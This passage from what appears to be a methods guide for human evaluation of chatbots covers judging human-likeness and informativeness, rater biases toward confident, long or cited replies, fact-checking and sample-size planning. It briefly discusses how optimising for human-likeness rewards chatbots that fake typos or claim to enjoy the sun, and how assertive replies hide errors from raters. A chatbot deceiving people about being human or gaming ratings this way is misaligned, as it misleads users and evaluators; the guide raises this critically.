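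Shared background may also help judges identify the human. Students were more accurate than Prolific workers against every machine in Jones and Bergen's experiment, possibly because they could ask a fellow student about things like the best lunch spots on campus. They still chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real student in 69 percent of games.

In a pilot, the team can ask annotators which chatbots they use and how often, preferably after the rating task so the question doesn't influence their ratings. A comparison among 12 people will be crude. But if the two heaviest users reject most of the replies that everyone else accepts, the main study should include enough heavy and light users to report their results separately.

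### Understanding, quality and usefulness

In the persona experiment, human-likeness changed while the model's abilities stayed the same. Speech systems can also score low on human-likeness while following the conversation well. None of the nine systems that Li, Gao and colleagues tested passed for human more than 31 percent of the time, while real people did so 87 percent of the time in English and 70 percent in Chinese. Yet the systems' ratings for logical coherence and memory were close to human level. They failed mainly because of features such as mechanical rhythm, weak emotional expression and the absence of "um". The dialogues typically lasted only 20 to 60 seconds, however, so they were an easy test of memory.

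Human-likeness was a better guide to quality for older chatbots than it is for current ones. DialoGPT's candidate-ranking version led people by three to four percentage points on each of relevance, informativeness and human-likeness when workers compared the two. Meena's human-likeness also closely tracked its developers' quality score. A reply that looked machine-written was often a bad reply then, but current chatbots write well enough that looking machine-written no longer implies that a reply is bad.

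Beliefs about who wrote a text can also influence ratings of its quality. In *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов*, Darth Sahara (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,682 participants rated AI-written stories as better and more engaging than human ones, especially when they wrongly believed that a person had written the AI stories. This strengthens the earlier suspicion that an annotator's answer about human-likeness can affect the next answer about informativeness.

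Evidence about usefulness comes from Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*. They developed an automatic score for human-like tone, which uses the language model GPT-2 to estimate whether a text is more likely to follow "He said" or "She said" than "It said":

HumT = log (P("He said" or "She said" + text) ÷ P("It said" + text))

HumT scores how human-like a text's tone is. "Hello!" gets a positive score, and a string of computer code gets a negative one. Cheng and colleagues applied HumT to more than 400,000 examples from five datasets that record which of two replies was preferred. People chose the preferred replies in four of the datasets, and an AI model chose them in the fifth, UltraFeedback. In all five, the preferred replies had a less human-like tone on average. Greetings were an exception, as people preferred "Hi! How can I help you?" to "State your query."

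The differences were small, at about 4 percent in the collection where they were largest, and they don't show that tone caused the preference. The competing replies often came from different models, so people may simply have preferred the better model. In one pair, a weak model claimed to be 30 when asked its age, while the preferred one explained that it was an AI.

Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating tone. They trained a version of Llama 3 to write in a less human-like way, using a method they call DumT, and compared it with the original on 500 prompts. Annotators preferred the new version for 40 percent of the prompts and the original for 36 percent, which is not a significant difference. This suggests that a chatbot can become less human-like without people liking it less. Some annotators liked the new version because it was less wordy or didn't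 pretend to be sorry, while others found the original more friendly and engaging.

HumT measures only tone, so it can't replace asking people whether a reply seems human. *Comparing Automatic Metrics with Human Perceptions*, a recent pilot with three chatbots, found that an automatic score for anthropomorphism did not align well with participants' perceptions. Three chatbots are too few to reject a metric, since two unrelated rankings of three systems have a one-in-six chance of matching exactly. But the result is a good reason for a team to compare any such score with its own annotators' answers before using it in the main study.

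### Whether human-likeness should be a goal

Human-likeness is worth measuring even if nobody wants to maximise it. Annotators who look for signs of a machine will find replies that misread the question or drift off topic, as they did in the Flashback pilot. Measuring human-likeness also helps assess the risk of deception. Jones and Bergen warn that models able to pass for people could be used for social engineering or to spread misinformation, and that the worst harms are likely to occur where people don't know they are talking to an AI.

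Some systems also have a legitimate reason to imitate people, such as those that simulate grooming conversations for prevention training, described earlier. But sounding human is not enough when models stand in for human research participants, because a simulated voter can write convincingly and still answer differently from the real voters it represents. Researchers therefore usually compare such models' survey answers or decisions with real people's, as *Who are you?* (2026) notes before proposing a "personal" imitation game.

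One argument against making human-likeness a general goal is that it may harm users. Cheng and colleagues cite research linking human-like systems to excessive trust, emotional dependence and the disclosure of private information. In their own data, human-like tone correlated strongly with language that suggests social closeness (r = 0.87), negatively with language that suggests high status (r = −0.80), and moderately with language that GPT-2 associates with women (r = 0.47). They argue that chatbots with this tone may reinforce stereotypes of women as subservient. These correlations describe GPT-2's associations and don't measure harm. The link with femininity may also come partly from the method, because the scores for human-likeness and femininity both use the phrase "She said".

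Optimising a chatbot for human-likeness would also reward some bad behaviour. Judges take typos, evasions and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person, so adding them may be the easiest way to raise the score. Honesty can also lower the score. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user asking, "Don't you love the feeling of sun on your skin?" A chatbot that answers that language models have no physical form would fail the Flashback question, while one that claims to enjoy the sun might pass.

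For most chatbots, fixing particular faults is more useful than raising the overall human-likeness score. Developers can ask annotators what revealed that each reply came from a chatbot, then separate the signs that make the reply worse, such as repetition or a misunderstood question, from those that only reveal its source, such as the chatbot saying plainly that it is an AI. Developers should work on the first group and have good reason to leave the second alone, even if the human-likeness score stays low as a result.

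## What informativeness judgements show

In the Flashback pilot, the majority of annotators thought that 48 percent of the model's replies added information to the discussion, compared with 83 percent of human replies. These judgements don't show that the replies were correct or that anyone learned anything from them.

People who read that a chatbot is informative may assume that its replies are new to the conversation, specific, relevant, true and useful. A reply can have some of these properties without the others.

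### Four replies to the same question

Suppose a hiker asks on a forum why pasta takes so long to cook in the mountains. Someone explains that water boils at a lower temperature high up. Annotators then judge one of these invented replies:

- **A:** "Yes, it's the altitude."
- **B:** "At 3,000 metres water boils at about 90 degrees. A pressure cooker gets round that."
- **C:** "At 3,000 metres water boils at about 90 degrees. A spoonful of salt brings it back up to 100."
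- **D:** "Mount Everest is 8,849 metres high."

| Reply | New | Specific | Relevant | True | Useful to the hiker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| D | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

C is wrong because a spoonful of salt raises the boiling point of a litre of water by less than half a degree. Asked whether each reply adds information, most annotators will say no to A and yes to B. Those who don't know that C is wrong will also say yes to C. Annotators may split on D, depending on whether they think an irrelevant fact counts. A team that sees only the yes/no answers therefore can't tell B from C, and may not be able to tell A from D.

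The team can separate A from D by asking annotators who say no to tick a reason, such as "repeats what we know" or "off topic". This takes a few seconds but doesn't help with C, because annotators can't report an error they haven't noticed.

Annotators also find it hard to keep the properties apart when a form lists them separately. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed crowd workers some replies that a model had written to an unrelated request. Workers rightly marked these replies as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. Similarly, some annotators might mark D as false.

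### Why annotators miss errors

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge whether a language model is right. Participants read a model's answer to a difficult academic or trivia question, along with its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They gave a correct answer a higher estimate than a wrong one only 59 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, were higher for a correct answer than a wrong one 75 to 78 percent of the time.

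On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and 82 percent of these matched the model's. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33 percent of the time. The model had been right on 39 percent of the same questions, so overruling it made the answers slightly less accurate.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, but *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found a similarly small difference for chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Participants gave correct answers an average accuracy rating of 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63, a gap of 0.16 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a correct answer would be rated higher than an incorrect one about 55 percent of the time. Correctness accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in ratings, about as much as the topic did.

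More careful annotators wouldn't solve this problem, because someone who doesn't know the subject and can't look it up has to judge a reply by signs such as how confident it sounds, how long it is and whether it cites sources.

### Sounding confident

Hosking and colleagues asked models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice, secretly telling them to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. Crowd workers checked the replies for factual errors, and the researchers checked a smaller set themselves. The table shows the percentage of replies in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

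| Style of reply | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported errors more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious replies, but less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. They missed these errors even though they were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and earned twice as much per pair of replies as workers who only rated quality.

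The researchers' percentages are less certain because the researchers checked only about 60 replies in each style. Errors appeared to double from cautious to assertive replies, but this could be due to chance or because cautious replies were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But the workers' figures cover several times as many replies, and they fell by more than two thirds with no sign that the assertive replies were more accurate.

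Steyvers and colleagues got a similar result by having models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' confidence in the answer rose at each step. Relying on this wording can be reasonable, because a chatbot that says it is unsure may be giving readers useful information. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But a chatbot that always sounds sure will have an unfair advantage when it is compared with another.

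### Length

The same experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. Participants trusted answers with long explanations most and answers with no explanation least, but the extra text didn't help them recognise correct answers. They gave the correct answer a higher estimate than a wrong one 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent of the time with none.

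In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could read the model's explanation of its earlier answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. They would probably have called the explanations informative, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

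Length doesn't help without limit, though. Hosking and colleagues found that annotators liked longer replies only up to the point where they became repetitive.

### Citations

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from chatbots that could search the web. They estimated that an answer one unit longer than the other on their normalised scale, but otherwise equal, would get about 58 percent of the votes, and that an answer with one more unit of citations would get about 55 percent. For simple factual questions, the effect of length was less than half as large.

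They also had a language model check whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Irrelevant citations had almost the same positive association with votes as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), so voters may have rewarded citations without opening them. But a chatbot that cites many pages, some of them irrelevant, may also write better answers, so the votes can't establish what caused the preference.

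*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions and saw answers with no citations, one or five. Average trust was 7.73 out of 10 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both gains are under 0.2 standard deviations. Participants hovered over a citation to see its address in only 10 percent of the answers that had citations.

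Some participants got links taken at random from other people's questions, and Ding and colleagues report that even these raised trust. But in their regression the gain was only about 0.13 points, compared with 0.39 for valid links, and with this many ratings 0.13 could be chance. The gap between valid and random links is also odd, because both looked like bare numbers until someone pointed at them, and few people did. The groups may have differed in how trusting their members were. The significance tests understated this possibility by treating ten ratings from one person as independent, so the experiment is weaker evidence than its p-values suggest.

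Researchers seem to react to citations differently from the general public. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 choices between AI answers to scientific questions, made by 102 researchers who could open the cited sources. When an answer's lead in the number of citations grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points. A one-standard-deviation increase in its lead in source variety raised that chance by 1.8 points, and length had no significant effect. The contrast with Search Arena may be due to the researchers' expertise or to the type of question. Among the language models that judged the same pairs, Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers, so replacing expert annotators with an LLM judge could bring the length effect back.

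### Whether informative chatbots are better to talk to

In the ABC-Eval study, Finch and colleagues tested how well each of their measures predicted the overall quality of a conversation. Students rated the quality of their own conversations with the bots, and outside annotators supplied the other measures, so no one person's general impression could influence both. Measures of expressed knowledge, such as informativeness ratings and the share of replies that used facts correctly, predicted quality poorly. Commonsense errors, such as recommending ice cream as a way to warm up, were among the best predictors.

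This makes sense for casual chat. The students had no assigned topic and didn't need to find anything out, so facts were welcome but not necessary, while a nonsensical remark could spoil the conversation. The bots also made commonsense errors in about 15 to 20 percent of their replies, so most students would have seen several.

The result doesn't show that knowledge is unimportant to users in general. A noisy measure is a poor predictor, and the separate comparison of annotator groups described earlier found almost no agreement between groups on informativeness. Also, if a current chatbot rarely makes commonsense errors, counting them won't explain why some of its conversations go better than others.

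Knowledge seems to matter more outside casual chat. Miroyan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on a general chat site, hiding the citations so they wouldn't reveal which version had search. Overall, the search version got 143 votes and the other got 156, with 245 ties, so neither had a significant lead. But on factual questions, voters significantly preferred the search version. On the site for search chatbots, the version without search lost to its rivals by 90 votes to 126.

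This is also good evidence that people respond to the content of an answer as well as its appearance. But their overall ratings give errors too little weight. In another experiment by Hosking and colleagues, factual errors lowered the quality score much less than refusing the request did. A team whose users want facts should therefore measure accuracy directly instead of inferring it from satisfaction scores.

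### Novices, experts and small talk

Whether a reply is useful depends on what the reader already knows. The hiker can use reply B, but a mountain guide would learn nothing from it.

*KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated user to study this problem. The program breaks a subject into concepts, records which ones the user knows, and updates the record after each chatbot reply. The simulated user learns a concept only if it understands the prerequisites and isn't already overloaded. Across nine language models, 65 percent of the concepts explained to simulated novices were too advanced or introduced too many at a time. For simulated advanced users, 89 percent of the explanations repeated something they knew. DeepSeek V4 taught novices the most but overloaded them more than all but one other model, while Gemini 3.1 Pro performed best for advanced users.

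These percentages depend on the simulator's assumptions, including that users never forget anything. Lee and colleagues compared the simulator with 705 real sessions in which novices, intermediates and advanced users talked to chatbots such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. When real users' scores clearly favoured one chatbot or teaching style over another, the simulator favoured the same one about 73 percent of the time. This agreement makes the general pattern plausible, but it is too weak to make small differences between models reliable.

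A reply can also be new and correct but impossible for the reader to use. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), five annotators followed each collaboration from the point of view of the person who had asked for help. Of 300 replies by AI agents, 191 were failed by a majority of the annotators. Annotators marked the passages that had stopped them and said whether a definition, a clear reference or some background was missing. A chatbot team can do the same, since "I don't know what this word means" is easier to act on than a low score.

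The value of information also varies with the type of conversation. Someone who posts a question on a forum wants an answer, so a reply that adds no information fails. In small talk, "Morning! Did you sleep well?" is a good reply to "Good morning!", and a fact about sleep cycles would be more informative but probably less welcome. Teams should therefore report informativeness separately for each topic group and not count low scores in small talk as faults.

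For the same reason, the team should make clear in the question whose knowledge counts. Annotators judge a reply against the conversation if asked "Does this add anything to the thread?", but against their own knowledge if asked "Did this tell you anything you didn't know?" If the team chooses the second question, it should ask annotators how well they know each topic before they see the replies, because a "no" from an expert means something different from a "no" from a novice.

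### Checking whether replies are true

The most direct remedy is a separate fact check, in which somebody compares each claim with a source and records the source. The team can save time by checking only the replies that annotators found informative. In the Flashback pilot, this would have meant checking about 57 model replies and 100 human ones, which would have taken about 26 hours at ten minutes each. The team could then have reported the share of replies that were both informative and correct, which is closer to what readers assume "informative" means.

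Long replies from current chatbots take more work to check because each may contain a dozen claims. A team can check a few random claims from each reply, but it must report the share of correct claims, not of correct replies. If 95 percent of claims are correct and errors are independent, about 54 percent of replies with 12 claims will have no errors.

Tone affects fact checkers too, so one person can first rewrite a reply's claims as a plain list, with entries such as "a spoonful of salt raises the boiling point from 90 to 100 degrees". Someone else then checks the list without seeing the reply or knowing who wrote it.

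Experts will catch more errors than ordinary readers and may be less impressed by length. But they are expensive, and a study of open-domain chat needs a different expert for almost every topic. It makes sense to have experts judge only truth and have ordinary readers judge novelty and usefulness.

### Checking whether anyone learned something

A quicker step is to ask annotators who say yes to write down what the reply added. In the sampling plan described earlier, if half of the 720 answers were yes and each note took 20 seconds, the notes would add two hours of work. Some annotators will have nothing to write. Others will write down specific beliefs, such as that salt makes water boil at 100 degrees, which gives the fact checker a short list to look into.

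In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) measured learning about debated topics, such as whether to ban bottled water. They asked 194 people to list arguments for and against, use either a chatbot or a search engine, and then list arguments again. They avoided a quiz because people might have learned from its questions what to look for. The two groups didn't differ significantly in the number of new arguments, but with about 97 people in each, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

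The researchers had planned to subtract the number of arguments in each person's first list from the number in the second. But most people didn't repeat their earlier arguments in the second list, so the subtraction was meaningless and the researchers had to count new arguments instead. A pilot with a handful of people would probably have revealed this.

Knowledge tests are more objective, but they take longer to prepare. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) had people learn about nutrition for eight days with either ChatGPT or Google, and tested them before and after. The test had nine multiple-choice and four open questions. The researchers first tried it on 11 people and removed questions that most could already answer. On average, the ChatGPT group learned less than the Google group, especially about applying and evaluating what they had read.

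Lee and colleagues also tested people before and after their sessions on mathematics, and calculated

knowledge gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (maximum score − score before)

Someone who improves from 4 to 7 out of 10 has a gain of 0.5. People who start with high scores have less room to improve, and the formula adjusts for this. However, it also makes their results erratic, since one lucky guess can take someone from 9 to 10 and give them the maximum gain of 1.

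In a pilot with single replies, half of the annotators could read a thread with the last reply and half without it, and then all could answer one factual question. After the pasta thread, the question might be whether salt would solve the hiker's problem. Reply C would be rated as informative, but annotators who read it would answer correctly less often. With 20 threads and 12 annotators, the team would collect 120 answers with the reply and 120 without it. That is enough to detect a rise from 40 to 60 percent correct, if answers about the same thread are close to independent. The main work is writing 20 questions with known answers, and many good replies, such as personal advice, are hard to test with such questions.

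### Separating style from content

The length-matched replies in the sampling plan show whether a chatbot still seems informative when it writes no more than a person would. Because the chatbot has to leave things out to shorten a reply, these replies can't be used to measure how much annotators reward length itself.

To measure how padding affects informativeness ratings, the team can take 20 replies and add a few sentences to each that contain no new facts. Half of the annotators see the original and half see the padded version. The team can do the same with confident and cautious versions of the same claims. Writing the versions takes an afternoon, but with 120 answers for each, the team can reliably detect only differences of about 18 percentage points or more. A smaller effect could still decide a close comparison between two chatbots.

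Hou and colleagues controlled for length statistically instead. Their model included the difference in length between two answers and a measure of how much of each answer's content was missing from the other, to separate the effect of extra content from that of length. This method works with thousands of comparisons, but a pilot has far too few.

### When the impression is what matters

Some teams only want to know whether people find a chatbot informative. That impression is the right thing to measure, accurate or not, if the aim is to predict whether users will enjoy a conversation or come back for another. Miroyan and colleagues defend their use of votes on similar grounds. They don't treat the preferred answer as the correct one, and they argue that only the person who asked a question knows what they wanted from it. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the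 original user only 68 percent of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

This argument is strongest for novelty and usefulness, since readers know best what was new to them. It is weaker when annotators judge replies to other people's questions, as they did in the Flashback pilot. Under the sampling plan, the team recruits people to make their own requests, so it can easily improve on this by showing them the chatbot's replies afterwards and asking whether the replies told them anything they wanted to know.

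A judgement that a reply is informative doesn't show that the reply is true. Someone can leave a conversation pleased even though the chatbot gave them the wrong dose of a medicine. If a team measures only impressions, it should write that annotators "found" the replies informative. If it also checks facts, it can report both results in one sentence, for example that annotators found 45 of 60 replies informative and a fact check found errors in nine of those 45.

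## Using the pilot to design the larger study

If annotators find 45 of 60 replies informative, the pass rate is 75 percent, but another 60 replies from the same chatbot would probably give a different figure. The 95 percent confidence interval, which shows how far off the pilot could plausibly be because of its limited sample, runs from 63 to 84 percent. That range is too wide for most final results, but the pilot can still help a team decide whether to run the main study, how large to make it and what to change.

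### What the Flashback figures support

Norlund and Stenbom reported percentages without intervals. The Wilson interval is a good choice for such data because it works well for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100 percent. If a share p of n replies pass, then

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With 120 replies of each kind, this gives:

| | Model replies | Human replies |
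|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 68% (60–76%) | 95% (90–98%) |
| Informative | 48% (39–57%) | 83% (76–89%) |
| Both | 46% (37–55%) | 83% (76–89%) |

The human replies did better than the model's, and the gap is far too large for the chance choice of threads to explain. But the pilot can't show whether the model is informative more or less than half the time.

The pilot also can't rank the forum sections. If each of the 12 sections had ten threads, a section with 5 passes out of 10 would have a confidence interval of 24 to 76 percent. Even if the model were equally good in all 12 sections, the best and worst would typically differ by about 50 percentage points by chance. The three most popular sections all scored below average, but with ten threads each, this would happen about one time in nine even if the sections didn't differ.

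### Why the real uncertainty is larger

The Wilson intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of threads but not from the choice of annotators. Suppose some people are stricter than others, so that their pass rates for the same replies have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. This alone would typically put the average of six randomly chosen people off by 10 ÷ √6, or about 4 points. Adding this to the uncertainty from the threads would widen the interval for human-likeness from 60–76 percent to roughly 56–80 percent. Using more threads would not reduce the uncertainty from the annotators.

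Six people are also too few to represent a population such as Flashback's users. If 20 percent of users shared a particular view of what a machine sounds like, a random group of six would include none of them about a quarter of the time. Norlund and Stenbom don't describe their annotators, so readers can't tell who the six might represent.

As with the DialoGPT judgements described earlier, the 360 answers to each question about the model's replies aren't independent. If answers about the same reply have a correlation of r, then

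equivalent number of independent answers = total answers ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of answers per reply. Kappa is a reasonable estimate of r here. With the range calculated earlier for human-likeness, 0.14 to 0.31, the 360 answers are worth about 220 to 280 independent ones, even before allowing for strictness. The same formula applies when several replies come from one conversation. If a team takes five replies from each of 24 conversations and their results correlate at 0.3, its 120 replies are worth about 55.

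Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated what happens when researchers ignore which annotator gave each rating. They repeatedly drew samples from real ratings and compared two artificial models, one of which had some of its answers randomly changed. In one dataset, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. When the simulation kept these batches together, the number of ratings needed for a significant result rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight measures, and from 500 to 1,000 on three others. The simulation tried only a few sample sizes, so the fivefold increase could be anything from twofold to tenfold. Even so, the result is a strong reason to record which annotator gave each rating.

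### How many replies a comparison needs

Suppose the main study will compare the current chatbot, with a pass rate of 68 percent, with a new version that might reach 75 percent. Researchers usually want at least 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. If each system answers different contexts, the number of independent replies needed per system is approximately

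n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level and 0.84 to 80 percent power. For rates of 68 and 75 percent, n is about 650 replies per chatbot. With three annotators per reply, comparing two chatbots takes 3,900 judgements, or 65 hours of work at a minute each.

The required number falls quickly as the difference grows:

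| Pass rates | Difference | Replies per system |
|---|---|---|
| 68% and 71.5% | 3.5 points | 2,700 |
| 68% and 75% | 7 points | 650 |
| 68% and 78% | 10 points | 305 |
| 68% and 83% | 15 points | 125 |

The team can often save work by having both systems answer the same contexts. Some contexts are easy enough for both to pass and some so hard that both fail, and neither kind shows which system is better. Only contexts where one passes and the other fails do. If the new version alone passes on 16 percent of contexts and the old one alone on 9 percent, their pass rates differ by 7 points and their results differ on 25 percent of contexts. McNemar's test compares the 16 with the 9. If d is the difference in pass rates and D the share of contexts with different results, the team needs about

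n = (1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²))² ÷ d²

The team would need 400 contexts if D is 25 percent and 240 if it is 15 percent. If the two systems' results were unrelated, D would be 41 percent and the team would need 650 contexts, the same number as without pairing.

Disagreement between annotators also raises D. In the Flashback pilot, two people judging the same model reply disagreed about its human-likeness 35 percent of the time. With one annotator per reply and different people for each system, even two identical chatbots would get different labels on about 35 percent of contexts. A majority label from three annotators varies less, so a paired design can reduce the required number of contexts by more.

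### Why the pilot's own difference is a poor guide

Researchers could use the difference observed in the pilot as the expected effect in these formulas. *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?* (Liu and Yamamoto, 2026) examined 580 studies that political scientists had registered in advance with some explanation of their sample size. In 84 of them, the researchers had taken the expected effect from a pilot or an earlier study.

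The formula divides by the square of the difference, so small errors in the pilot's estimate of that difference become large errors in the recommended sample size. Suppose the true pass rates are 68 and 75 percent, and the pilot tests each system on 120 different contexts. The observed difference will have a standard error of about 6 points. Half of such pilots will show a difference between roughly 3 and 11 points, and the other half will be further from the true value. A pilot that shows 3 points leads to a recommendation of about 3,500 replies per system, while one that shows 11 points leads to about 250.

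About one pilot in nine will show a difference of 14 points or more. A team that sees 68 and 82 percent will plan for about 146 replies per system, which gives it only a 26 percent chance of detecting the true 7-point difference. Another one in nine will show the new version doing no better than the old one, and the team may abandon a real improvement.

Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, describe a further problem they call follow-up bias. Researchers tend to continue only if the main study suggested by the pilot is feasible, which favors pilots that overestimated the effect. If the team in this example can collect at most 305 replies per system, it will continue only after seeing a difference of about 10 points or more. About 30 percent of pilots will show such a difference, and all of the resulting main studies will have less than 50 percent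 power.

Liu and Yamamoto make a similar criticism of researchers who continue only if a pilot looks "promising", meaning a difference of between one and two standard errors. These researchers could have worked out before collecting any data that the recommended main study would always be between about two and eight times the size of the pilot.

Waiting for a significant result in a small pilot doesn't help, because such a result can exaggerate the difference between the systems. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, one of which 65 percent of people prefer. A study with 25 people has only about a 30 percent chance of finding a significant preference. The result is significant only if at least 18 of the 25 choose the same system, so every significant result shows a preference of at least 72 percent,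 which overstates the true 65 percent.

*Pilot Studies*, guidance from NCCIH at the US National Institutes of Health, says that a pilot's goal isn't to test hypotheses and that researchers should choose its size on practical grounds.

### What to use instead

The team can base the larger study's sample size on the smallest difference that would affect a decision. For instance, if the new version costs twice as much to run, the team might switch to it only if it raises the share of informative replies by at least 10 points. The team would set this threshold without using the pilot's result for the new version. Detecting a rise from 48 to 58 percent takes about 390 replies per system.

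A team with a fixed budget can instead calculate the smallest difference its study could reliably detect. If it can afford 300 replies per system, it can reliably detect a difference of about 10 points but not one of 5. If a 5-point difference would matter, the team would need to find more money or ask a simpler question. Liu and Yamamoto recommend this approach but warn that the result is still sensitive to the difference the researchers choose.

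A study that doesn't compare systems can choose its sample size based on how accurate its estimate needs to be. *Sample Size Justification* (Lakens, 2022) lists this as one of six ways to justify a sample size. Estimating a pass rate of about 68 percent to within 5 points requires about 335 independent replies, while estimating it to within 3 points requires about 930.

The pilot is more useful for estimating how much results vary. With yes/no answers, the variation in a pass rate follows from the rate itself and is greatest at 50 percent, so a team can plan for 50. It is harder to guess how much annotators differ and how often two systems get different results on the same context. If the systems differ on 15 of 60 contexts in the pilot, the confidence interval for that share is about 16 to 37 percent. To detect a 7-point difference between the systems, the team would need about 250 contexts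 at the lower end and 590 at the upper end. It should plan for a share near the upper end, or check the share partway through the main study without looking at which system is ahead.

### Simulating the study before running it

The formulas don't cover every design. Card and colleagues recommend simulation, which can handle several replies per context, unequal groups or strict annotators:

1. Choose a plausible pass rate for each system, and decide how much contexts and annotators vary.
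2. Have a program generate made-up answers for the planned number of replies and annotators.
3. Run the significance test planned for the real data.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and count how often the test finds a significant difference in the right direction. That share is the power.

The team should then repeat the simulation with less favourable assumptions, because a pilot with 12 annotators gives only a rough idea of how much people differ.

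Simulation can reveal problems that more replies won't solve. If every annotator judges both systems equally often, differences in their general strictness largely cancel out, but annotators may still disagree about which system is better. Suppose the difference in pass rates between the two systems varies by annotator, with a mean of 7 points and a standard deviation of 10. With 12 annotators, the average difference would have a standard error of about 3 points even if each annotator judged a million replies, so power could not exceed about 68 percent. With 40 annotators, the study could reach 80 percent power, but it would need about 1,100 replies per system instead of 650, assuming one answer per reply and no pairing.

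Card and colleagues used such simulations to judge the human evaluations in papers from a large language-processing conference in 2019. In 69 percent of the 117 comparisons they collected, researchers had tested 100 items or fewer, and three ratings per item was the most common choice. With the variation found in most of the large datasets they examined, 100 items and three workers gave enough power only if the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 20 percentage points, or nearly a full point on a five-point scale. The datasets contained ratings rather than yes/no answers, so a chatbot team should replace these estimates with its own where it can.

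### More replies or more annotators

A team with money for 360 answers could have three people judge each of 120 replies, or one person judge each of 360. For a pass rate calculated from individual answers, the uncertainty has three sources:

variance = R ÷ replies + P ÷ people + E ÷ answers

R is the real variation between replies, P is the variation in people's strictness, and E is all other variation, including momentary errors. The table assumes a pass rate of 60 percent, with R = 0.06, P = 0.01 and E = 0.17. This P matches the standard deviation of 10 points used earlier, and this R is consistent with the agreement in the Flashback pilot.

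| Replies | Annotators per reply | People in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3 | 6 | 5.1 points |
| 360 | 1 | 6 | 4.8 points |
| 36 | 10 | 24 | 5.1 points |
| 120 | 3 | 24 | 3.7 points |
| 360 | 1 | 24 | 3.2 points |

Every design uses 360 answers. Using more replies helps a little, but using 24 people instead of 6 helps much more. Each person then judges 15 replies instead of 60, although the team has to recruit and train 18 more people.

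Research on machine translation also supports rating more items, rather than collecting more ratings per item, when the aim is to rank systems. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that repeated studies ranked systems more consistently with one rating for each of n documents than with two ratings for each of n/2 documents.

Other recent work seems to recommend the opposite. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons between models on several datasets of human judgements. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, but the design that needed the fewest ratings almost always used more than ten per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary of this work for Google, says that the usual three to five raters are often not enough.

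The recommendations differ mainly because the studies measure different things. Korn and Welty explain that more items help most when researchers want to know whether a model matches the majority answer, while more raters help when they want to know whether it matches the range of opinion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also reports that, in simulations, extra raters helped more when models were compared by their average distance from people's ratings, and extra items helped more when they were compared by the number of items on which each came closer to those ratings.

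These simulations concern models that predict people's answers, such as whether a comment is toxic. A chatbot study that only needs an overall pass rate is closer to the translation example. If the team also wants to know which replies divide readers, it needs several annotators per reply, and perhaps ten or more for a small set to be studied closely. With only three annotators, all three will agree a quarter of the time on a reply that half of all readers find human-like.

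A practical compromise is to have three annotators judge each reply, with many different groups of three spread across the replies. This keeps majority labels fairly steady for paired comparisons without making the result depend on a few people.

### A small study that stays within its limits

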